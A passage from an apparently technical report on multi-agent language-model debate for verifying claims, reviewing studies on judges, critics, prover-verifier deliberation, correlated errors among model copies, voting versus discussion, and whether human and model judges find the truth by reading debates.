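The full debates contained two rounds of speeches after the critic's first assessment. Elasky and colleagues also tried a version that stopped after that assessment. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same ruling in both versions on 94 to 99% of questions, and the differences in macro-F1 were within the margin of error.

In the smaller Qwen pairing, the extra speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, with no gain in macro-F1. A weak judge seems to become more likely to accept as it reads more, which is undesirable in a system that tries to avoid false acceptances.

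Stopping early also saves tokens and money. For the larger Qwen pair, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens per problem, while the short version used 31,000. With the two Claude models, the cost per puzzle fell from about $1.55 to $0.76. These figures don't include writing the original answer.

Chen and colleagues found that extra rounds made little difference to ColMAD and reduced accuracy when the debaters had assigned sides. None of these debaters had been trained to debate, and speeches that don't change a ruling may still be useful in training. For a pipeline that runs debates only to check claims, a sensible default is one claim, one criticism and one ruling. If the criticism introduces new evidence, the proposer should be allowed to reply, because it may have an answer the judge can check.

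### Recording a verdict, or none

Elasky and colleagues recommend letting the judge find that neither side has supported its case. On claim (d), this would be the right finding if the proposer relied only on the dates and the critic relied only on the college's existence. Without that option, the judge would have to rule for one side even though both arguments were weak.

Sedoc and colleagues make withholding acceptance the main purpose of their procedure, called prover–verifier deliberation. It has no separate judge, and the verifier never argues for an answer of its own:

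1. The proposer gives an answer with its smaller claims and a short explanation.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it for a definite flaw, or challenges the least convincing of the smaller claims.
3. After a challenge, the proposer defends that claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. The attempt counts as a rejection if the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected the answer after 12 turns.

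An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the proposer never changed it. An answer that changed under questioning may be right, but the change suggests that the proposer was unsure. Any answer that fails either condition goes to a person, a stronger model or some other check.

Sedoc and colleagues tested this on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

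| Proposer and verifier | Accepted unchanged | Right among those | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
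| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

In the first row, the procedure accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right, using about three model calls per question. Judging a verifier also requires knowing how often the answers it doesn't accept are right. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, 97.3% of those Flash-Lite accepted were right, but so were 90.7% of those it didn't accept. The verifier added little because Gemini 3.1 Pro was already good at the questions.

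A plain vote accepted answers on more questions than deliberation with a compulsory challenge, and those answers were right more often, but it took eight calls per question instead of about six. Eight separate answers from Sonnet 4.6 all agreed on 72% of the questions, and they were right on 91.5% of those. The two methods missed different errors. Answers that passed both, on 54% of the questions, were right 96.3% of the time, so a pipeline might use deliberation in addition to a vote.

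On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think it challenged answers in subjects it half understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. Detecting this reversal requires knowing which answers were right, although they describe it as a warning available without an answer key. A council would therefore discover the problem only by first testing the verifier on settled claims.

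Another version allowed up to six attempts and counted an answer as reliable if any attempt ended in acceptance. Retrying makes sense when a system has to produce answers, but it weakens a check because a false claim gets up to six chances to pass. A pipeline should fix the number of attempts in advance and record every attempt.

### Whether anyone has proposed the right answer

A judge can only choose among the answers it receives. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate the supply of right answers from the selection among them. They study group discussion among four agents, and compare its final answer with a vote taken before the agents communicate. The questions fall into three groups:

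- On a share *V* of questions, the vote is already right. Discussion spoils a fraction *L* of these.
- On a share *H*, the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. Discussion recovers a fraction *R*.
- On the remaining share *N*, nobody has the right answer at the start. Discussion finds it in a fraction *I* of cases.

The gain over the vote is therefore

*H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*.

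This refines the break-even calculation for triggers by separating wrong answers by whether an agent had already proposed the right one. In one test of the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 questions, the vote was right on 72.3%, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. *H* was therefore 11.7%, the gain that a perfect choice among the first answers would have produced. Discussion added 4.0 points. After five rounds, at least one of the four agents still had the right answer on only 76.3% of the questions, so the discussion had eliminated some of the right minority answers it was meant to rescue.

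Zhao and colleagues isolated selection by keeping the question and proposed answers fixed and changing only the messages one agent received from its peers. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Most of the gain came from OLMo3-7B, which improved by 56 and 58 percentage points on the two question sets, while Qwen3-4B improved by 14 and 4. A model that agreed with its peers whether or not they were right would also improve, so this result alone doesn't show that the agents could recognise good reasoning.

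In a second, more informative test, Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong explanations of the same length and removed every mention of the answer. The right explanations still made both models favour the right answer more, on both question sets. They also checked whether a better way of choosing among the first answers could explain the benefit of discussion. Choosing better raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, and two or three rounds of discussion added about two more points. They don't conclude that debate is generally better than voting, and on one set of mathematics problems all four groups of OLMo agents were less accurate after discussion than in their initial vote.

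The sources already provide both dates for claim (c), so the debate starts with good candidate answers, but this may not be true of claim (d). If passengers switched to the bus because a car park closed, and neither side has thought of that, the judge will choose between the fare cut and the college. Before the debate, the pipeline can prompt several instances separately for possible causes and give both sides the full list. A cause that only one instance mentions should stay on the list, since it may be the right one.

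### When the proposer accepts bad criticism

In some systems the proposer revises its work after reading the criticism, without waiting for a judge. Parmar and colleagues studied this in data cleaning, where debate had helped find bad cells but not write whole cleaning procedures. The proposer, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed with 95.3% of the critic's points, and 51.9% of the operations it added during the debate addressed problems that did not exist in the data.

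Rewording the critic's instructions didn't reliably solve this. Parmar and colleagues tried six versions, from aggressive to minimal, and all six lowered accuracy at filling in missing values. The worst was a checklist, with which the critic rejected 66.3% of the valid values. The critic had to check whether a proposed value already appeared in the table, which is a sensible test for a suspicious entry but not for a missing one.

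They then let the critic run code on the table, and told the proposer to act only on criticism that cited specific data. The score here is the share of operations that refer to columns that exist:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One model | 0.814 |
| One model that checks its own work by running code | 0.801 |
| Proposer and critic, text only | 0.743 |
| Proposer and critic, with code | 0.817 |
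| The same, and the proposer requires evidence | 0.867 |

Only the last arrangement significantly beat one model working alone. Requiring evidence seems to have helped because it made the proposer more selective. In a related test with a text-only critic, the same requirement reduced the proposer's agreement from 95.3% to 60.3%.

Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, since one model with the same tools did no better than before. Their table supports this less firmly than they suggest. With code but without the evidence rule, the version with a critic scored 0.817 and the self-checking version scored 0.801, and they did not try the self-checking version with that rule. The score also measures something a deterministic checker can test completely, since a few lines of code could reject every operation on a missing column without a critic.

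The evidence rule is still worth copying for claims that a checker can't settle. An objection to claim (d) should point to a figure, a passage or a calculation. An objection like "Other factors may have contributed" is true of almost any rise in passengers and gives the proposer no reason to change its answer.

### A test before deployment

Elasky and colleagues advise testing the critic and the judge on a small set of labelled examples before using debate. The test below adds checks from the other studies. It can reuse the settled claims that the council collected to set the trigger.

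1. **Score the critic and the judge separately.** Give each one the claim and the evidence without any speeches, and calculate its macro-F1. If the critic isn't clearly better, leave debate out. If it is much better, try using its assessment directly.

2. **Read the judge's reasons.** A person marks whether the judge did any checking of its own, with and without a critic present. With 50 to 90 rulings in each group, the margin of error is 10 to 13 points, which is small enough to reveal a collapse like the one from 82% to 31%.

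3. **Insert false criticisms.** Attach invented objections to claims known to be true, and count how often the judge or the proposer accepts them. None of these studies ran exactly this test, but Parmar and colleagues' 95.3% is a good reason to try it.

4. **Run the short debate in both orders.** Count the rulings that change when the speeches change places. If many do, the judge is responding to position, and a longer debate is unlikely to cure that.

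5. **Compare it with simpler methods.** Use the same ones as when setting the trigger. Try rebuttals last, and keep them only if they correct more rulings than they spoil.

6. **Compare accepted claims with the rest.** More of the accepted claims should turn out to be true, and this should hold for each kind of claim. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on Humanity's Last Exam overall, but in engineering only 31% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 56% of the others. That reversal rests on 25 questions, so it may be chance, but an average would have hidden it.

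As with the trigger, a small set of settled claims can reveal only large effects. On 120 puzzles, the Gemini pairing gained 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 23 points.

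## When the debaters are copies of the same model

Suppose three instances of one model examine the claim that the fare cut caused most of the rise in passengers, and all three accept it. Their three verdicts may give the council little more evidence than one would. The instances had the same training on the same text, so they tend to make *correlated errors*, meaning they get the same questions wrong.

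### What three votes are worth

Say that each instance is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If the three instances share a single draw half the time, the same answer appears three times in those cases, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. This lowers the majority's overall accuracy to 84.8%. If they always share a draw, the majority is right 80% of the time and the second and third instances add nothing.

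Correlation does even more damage to the meaning of a unanimous vote. For a question with two possible answers:

| How often the three share one draw | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| Half the time | 84.8% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
| Always | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

As the errors become more correlated, agreement becomes more common and less informative. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which row applies.

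Because a model's output is partly random, running it several times removes some one-off slips, but a misconception will recur. Chang and Chang argue that repeated answers from one model come from closely related probability distributions, so agreement among them may reflect the model rather than the facts.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines how much of the benefit of group discussion comes from the discussion itself. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven question sets, including ones on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. The study compared a majority vote on the first answers with the vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion, in three designs that differed in which answers each copy could read.

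| Average over seven sets | One instance | Best of nine forms of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote needed five model calls per question, fewer than even two rounds of discussion. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic (99% against 76%) and school mathematics (94.0% against 88.7%). On the other five sets, the same form of discussion averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. The results therefore support the claim that voting is about as good as discussion and needs fewer model calls, more than the claim that it is better. Results for three instances of GPT-4 were similar, with the vote and one round of discussion within a point of each other on each of four sets.

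Choi and colleagues also found that changing how final answers are extracted can reverse the result. On school mathematics problems, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% when they extracted answers with Du and colleagues' rule. When they told the model to state its final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Part of the advantage earlier work reported for discussion may have come from software that misread correct answers.

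### A model in which discussion adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Its belief in the right answer, *p*, is that answer's share of the total weight.

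Let the total weight be *A*, and let the agent hear *n* answers from agents whose beliefs also average *p*. It can expect *n* × *p* of those answers to be right, so its expected new belief is

(*A* × *p* + *n* × *p*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall on any evening but does not change on average.

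In an example with three agents, each starts with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so *p* is 80%. If all three answer correctly in the first round, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 7/8, or 87.5%. It falls to 75% if two do, 62.5% if one does, and 50% if none do. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still exactly 80%. But a majority vote after the discussion is right only 88.4% of the time, down from 89.6%, because all three agents have heard the same answers and their beliefs move together. In this model, discussion leaves each agent as accurate as before but makes the agents' errors more correlated.

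The martingale result holds if the agents start out identical and all hear one another's answers, or if each agent hears only its own. It can fail for three agents in a line, where the middle one hears more answers than the others. It can also fail for individual agents when the models differ, although the group's combined belief may still be a martingale.

The theorem's most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons. If agents found right explanations more convincing than wrong ones, they would give more weight to right answers, and their expected belief in the right answer would rise. If they deferred to confident mistakes, it would fall. The theorem doesn't establish which of these describes a language model.

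To test how much a bias towards the truth could achieve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze every right answer once an agent had given it. With five rounds, accuracy in formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. In the versions without a key, agents kept or copied the majority's answer. Those versions averaged at most 76.3% on Qwen, better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the plain vote.

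Their data only partly fit the model. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents stayed at about 80% in medicine but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. Choi and colleagues call the trajectories "essentially flat", which poorly describes the drop in formal logic.

Zhao and colleagues treat the martingale as a boundary case that some models exceed. Their tests with explanations that left out the answer showed that correct reasoning can sway a model more than incorrect reasoning of the same length. They also compared discussion among four agents with a vote among 20 separate answers, using similar amounts of compute. Discussion averaged 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% for Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% against 58.2% for OLMo3-7B. The Qwen3-4B lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8 without the 60 moral questions, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. For the smaller and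 older Qwen2.5-3B, discussion showed little gain over voting.

### When the copies share a misconception

Debate can have large effects on particular questions even when its average effect is zero. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) describes a mechanism that would keep a group at its starting answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In their theory, a model infers an underlying idea from the question and answers from that idea. Each answer it reads from another agent increases the weight it gives to ideas that would have produced that answer.

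Estornell and Liu prove three things about this process:

- With identical models, the chance that another round changes the leading idea approaches zero as the number of agents grows.
- If enough answers rest on one idea, they drown out the minority's answers and the question itself.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end.

Adding copies can't correct a misconception they all share. Estornell and Liu expect models from different developers to share many misconceptions too, because their training data overlap.

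The first two results describe very large groups, so we can infer little from them about three agents. All three also assume that other agents' answers influence a model only through the idea it infers from them. Still, the theory suggests a remedy, which Estornell and Liu call diversity pruning. Before each round, the system passes on the answers that differ most from one another and drops the near-duplicates. If four instances attribute a rise in passengers to the fare cut and one attributes it to a closed car park, the agents would see each explanation once in the next round.

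### Three roles, one model

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat instances on judging whether the supplied evidence supports a claim, a task close to verification. The instances had the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. They read the same evidence and judged the claim separately, then saw one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. Fixed rules combined the verdicts.

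Ji ran the panel on 1,950 examples from six sets and measured how strongly the roles' errors coincided. The measure, *φ*, is 0 if two roles' errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they err on exactly the same examples. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to. It is calculated from the average *φ* of the three pairs, using the formula that Shao and colleagues cite for partly copied sources.

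| Set | Single judge right | Panel right | *φ*, advocate and expert | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | 0.89 | 1.4 |

The panel did reliably better than the single judge on VitaminC and Composed and reliably worse on SciFact. These differences don't measure the effect of debate, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the difference on VitaminC went from +8.5 points to −1.3. Ji didn't compare the panel with a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge given the same evidence.

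The measurements inside the panel don't have this problem. The agents' second-round arguments were mostly very similar to their earlier ones. On WiCE, the skeptic's errors differed considerably from the advocate's (*φ* = 0.29), so the skeptic had something to contribute. But any two agents could settle the verdict before the skeptic's veto was considered, and the advocate and the expert usually erred together.

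Rewriting the roles' instructions helped little. On 120 further examples, the best of seven rewrites raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, which isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of rewrites tried. The gain came from seven examples on which the panel had previously abstained. All eight versions, including the original, failed on the same 49 examples.

### Discussion compared with working alone

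*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) includes a control that most studies of discussion lack. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the discussion condition, each copy saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone makes a difference. A vote among the ten copies gave the final answer in every condition.

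| Questions and model | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens: discussion | Tokens: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (GSM-Hard)** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| **Science, logic, accounting (MMLU-Hard)** | | | | | |
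| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than discussion in all six comparisons and used about 30 to 45% as many tokens. The two differences for Llama could be due to chance. On mathematics, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving, although the unrelated reasoning may have included useful arithmetic.

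Ministral copies that had the right answer to a mathematics problem abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses. On the same problems, Qwen copies corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and made only 6.9% of their right ones wrong. By the break-even formula, discussion at those rates raises accuracy if it starts below 73%, so discussion probably helped Qwen, but less than working alone did.

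Discussion also made the copies agree more without making them more accurate. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies backed the most popular answer after discussion, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but that answer was right less often. The voting table shows the same pattern, with agreement becoming more common as it becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right.

All three models are small, and five of the six rows are based on 100 questions each. Larger models may resist pressure from their peers better, but they don't necessarily gain from discussion. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) try to explain, among other puzzles, why the gains from debate have not replicated on contemporary frontier models. They point out that an instance reading another's work has to decide whether to trust it and, if not, what to write instead.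 A copy may detect a mistake without having a better answer.

These experiments mostly concern groups that choose an answer by voting, and they don't rule out using a critic that runs on the same model as the proposer. Elasky and colleagues used such critics, which helped when they were better than the judge at assessing answers.

### What different models, evidence and tools can add

The argument against using copies also supports drawing on more varied sources. A second model may lack the first one's misconceptions, a second document may contain a fact that the first one omits, and a program can return a result that neither model would have produced. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls for mixing models, and Ji recommends trying models whose errors are known to differ.

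The evidence for mixing models is fairly thin. In ColMAD, the collaborative format, the pairs of different models gained little over the better model alone. The pair in Liu and colleagues' system still agreed on some wrong answers, so using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

Copies of the same model can be made to differ somewhat. Zhao and colleagues made many versions of a model by adding small random changes to its weights, then picked four whose right answers complemented one another. Discussion among these four beat ordinary discussion by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the model and the selection method. One method selected versions by how their answers agreed, without an answer key.

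Giving each copy a persona is an easier way to vary a model, but the results are mixed. When Choi and colleagues gave five copies of Qwen different professions, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7% and the best form of discussion scored 89.0%.

Giving each instance different evidence has the clearest rationale. Ji's three agents could not discover a missing source, however long they talked, because none of them had it. For the claim about the fare cut, one instance could receive the ticket sales, another the college's enrolment figures and a third the counts from a city that kept its old fares. Each would then know something the others could not work out. Tools can also supply missing information. In *DynaDebate* (2026), agents start from different solution paths, and a verification agent can use external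 tools during the debate. In the council's case, that agent could calculate how much of the rise occurred on the college's route.

### AEGIS-D: five roles and up to 25 calls

The strongest result in favour of a panel comes from competition mathematics. *When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS-D, in which five "heterogeneous" agents check a proposed answer. An appendix to *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, with the same 195 answers to 58 problems and the same headline figures. According to the appendix, all five agents are GPT-5.2 with different instructions. One looks for errors in the algebra, one checks whether each theorem applies, one solves the problem from scratch, one tests boundary cases and one checks the numbers.

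The agents exchange arguments for up to five rounds, and in each round every agent must answer an opposing claim and perform a new check. An agent can find that the evidence supports the answer, refutes it, or is insufficient. The system accepts an answer only if at least three agents find support for it. Failing to find a mistake doesn't count as support.

Of the 195 answers, 58 were right and 137 wrong. The table gives averages over three runs.

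| | One GPT-5.2 judge | Five-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every answer classified correctly | 19.3 of 58 | 34.7 of 58 |

Stricter acceptance alone would not explain this, because it normally reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and here both fell. So instances of one model can verify much better together than one instance does in a single attempt, at least on problems where each can perform new checks.

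The comparison doesn't show why the debate did better than the single judge. The judge made one call per answer, while the debate made up to 25 and also used different roles, an exchange of arguments and a strict acceptance rule. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole system, including its larger budget.

Sun and colleagues tried to separate the causes by testing all four combinations of two design choices. They report that, after accounting for repeated verification, most of the remaining fall in false acceptances came from the acceptance rule and the different roles. If that holds up, extra computation isn't the whole explanation. But the benefit of different roles would come from varied instructions, since all five agents ran on one model. AEGIS-D offers no evidence that five different models would do better, or that the agents needed to exchange arguments. Testing whether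 the exchange matters would require keeping the same five roles, acceptance rule and number of calls while having each agent work alone.

### Measuring shared errors on labelled cases

A designer can measure correlated errors on the settled claims already collected for the trigger. Each instance judges every claim before it sees any other instance's verdict, and a program marks the verdicts right or wrong. Suppose two instances, A and B, each judge 200 claims:

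| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 144 | 16 |
| A wrong | 16 | 24 |

Each is wrong on 40 claims, or 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4% of the claims, or 8. They are in fact both wrong on 24, or 12%. When two instances have the same error rate *q* and are both wrong on a share *b* of the claims,

*φ* = (*b* − *q*²) / (*q* × (1 − *q*)) = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

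A *φ* of 0.5 corresponds to sharing a draw half the time, as in the middle row of the voting table.

A high *φ* doesn't prove that sharing a model causes the shared errors, because any two judges will tend to fail on the same hard claims. The designer should therefore have a different model judge the same 200 claims. If its errors coincide with A's just as often, switching to it adds little independence. If *φ* drops to 0.2, the different model gives a better second opinion than another copy would, provided it is about as accurate. Extreme verdicts can also inflate *φ*. On Ji's Composed set, the panel accepted only 3.8% of the supported claims, so its members nearly always made the same mistake of rejecting them.

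For verification, the program should count errors on false claims separately. The single judge in the AEGIS-D study accepted 18% of the wrong answers. If a second judge had the same error rate but its errors were independent, both would accept only about 3% of them. If it always made the same mistakes as the first, both would still accept 18%, so requiring two approvals would not help. Where a claim has several possible answers, the program should also record which wrong answer each instance gave. If two instances give different wrong dates for the fare cut, the pipeline can at least detect the disagreement.

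The designer should also count the claims on which at least one instance is right but the majority is wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that, after discussion, at least one of the ten Ministral copies had the right answer on 81% of the MMLU-Hard questions, while the vote chose it on only 62%. With a gap that large, the designer needs a better way to choose among the answers. If there is hardly any gap, the group needs new evidence or a different model.

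Separating the effect of model variety from that of extra computation requires testing four versions of the panel, all with the same number of calls and the same rule for combining verdicts: copies working alone, copies in discussion, different models working alone, and different models in discussion. Sixty settled claims are too few for these comparisons. At a 20% error rate, each instance would make about 12 mistakes, and two independent instances would share two or three of them by chance.

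## Whether judges find the truth by reading a debate

Different models and new evidence improve what the debaters can offer, but a judge still has to recognise which side is right. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether judges can do this on questions with known answers. Reading a debate has made human judges more accurate in most of these tests, but it has made model judges more accurate in some and less accurate in others.

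### The first experiments

The early tests used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for competing answers, first in one turn and then in two. Neither format helped people answer the questions (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*; *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

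A year later, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, where they heard only one side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They report that model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it, while human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive, as Irving and colleagues' original proposal would predict if lies are easier to refute than to tell.

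Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on a much wider range of tasks, which Mester's *Arguing for the Truth?* says included mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate offered little improvement over letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

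### Why a hidden text makes such a difference

The model judges in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' experiment had not seen the stories they were asked about, and without a debate they scored 48%, about what guessing between two answers would give. They started with few right answers that a debate could change to wrong ones, and almost anything accurate in the debate was new to them.

Quotations also make the judge's task easier. Suppose the question is why a character left a ship. The debater with the true answer can probably quote a passage that gives the reason. The other debater has to use a passage that only seems to fit, and the first can then quote the next sentence to show that it doesn't. The judge can compare a few lines of text instead of working out the plot.

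If the judge has already read the story, the quotations add much less. The judge starts with an opinion, and the debate can help only by changing it when it is wrong, but the same arguments may also change it when it is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains its own results in a similar way, suggesting that debate works better when it gives judges information they lack than when it has to revise a belief.

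Kenton and colleagues also objected that hidden texts represent only a small part of the advantage an AI system would have if it surpassed people. Such a system will probably reason better and know more, while the debater in these experiments has only read an extra document.

The sources on the fare cut are short enough for the judge to read in full, so a council has no reason to hide them. The gains from the hidden-text experiments are more relevant when the judge can't read the material, perhaps because it runs to thousands of pages. Even then, a pipeline should test whether the judge does just as well with the relevant extracts and no debate.

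### Ten scientific topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compares people and models on the same material, using results from 507 people and more than 75,000 judgements by models. The questions cover ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic has ten pairs of statements, and each pair contains one true statement and one false one.

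One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Before answering, each person said whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used these general beliefs to balance each group between people who started with right and wrong ideas about a topic.

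Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence their judgment. A separate group questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate.

| Human judges | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
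| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = .028, below the usual threshold of .05). If debate had no effect, a change at least this large would occur about 2.8% of the time. Consultancy barely changed accuracy but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than debate produced.

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 people, and that group started with unusually low scores. People who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% when they answer again, so part of the rise may be luck. The two groups also differ less clearly in their final scores than in how much they changed. The final scores are about nine points apart, with a margin of error of about 15.

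Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, 48.5% of the 324 people were right before reading the debate and 58.6% were right after. Of those who changed their answers, 58 went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The gain of ten points is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but much less likely to be due to chance.

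The debates corrected 35% of the wrong answers and overturned 16% of the right ones. By the formula for triggers, these rates put the break-even accuracy at about 69%. At the same rates, a group of officers who got 80% of such questions right would fall to about 74%. Experts may be harder to mislead than members of the public, but the result for people who know little about a topic can't be assumed to apply to people who know a lot.

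People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Overall, 61.3% of judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question from the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the final score was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, 95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). This result doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions.

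The argument that the benefit of reading a debate transfers to related questions relies on this group scoring within a point of the people who answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better for the related questions, so the result is also consistent with a large loss of benefit. A council that uses a debate to settle the date of the fare cut shouldn't treat the same debate as evidence about anything else in the report.

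### The same debates with model judges

The researchers gave the same debates to models. With no instruction about what to believe, the models already knew most of the answers:

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
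| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

GPT-5.2 judged more accurately with debate, while Gemma, a small open model, fell to the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, though the drop just missed statistical significance. Debate corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers and overturned 17 of its 162 right ones. Consultancy, which has no opposing debater, lowered Sonnet's accuracy by about as much, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so adding an opponent did little to protect it from being misled. All of these models are older than the best ones now available, and a newer judge might well do better. Still, the results differed enough between models that general reputation is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

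One explanation is that debate works when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit from its arguments, and Gemma may be too weak to follow them. The results for people don't fully fit this explanation, because they presumably knew the least compared with the debaters, yet gained the most. The researchers call the explanation tentative, since they didn't vary the gap in ability directly and people differ from models in many other ways.

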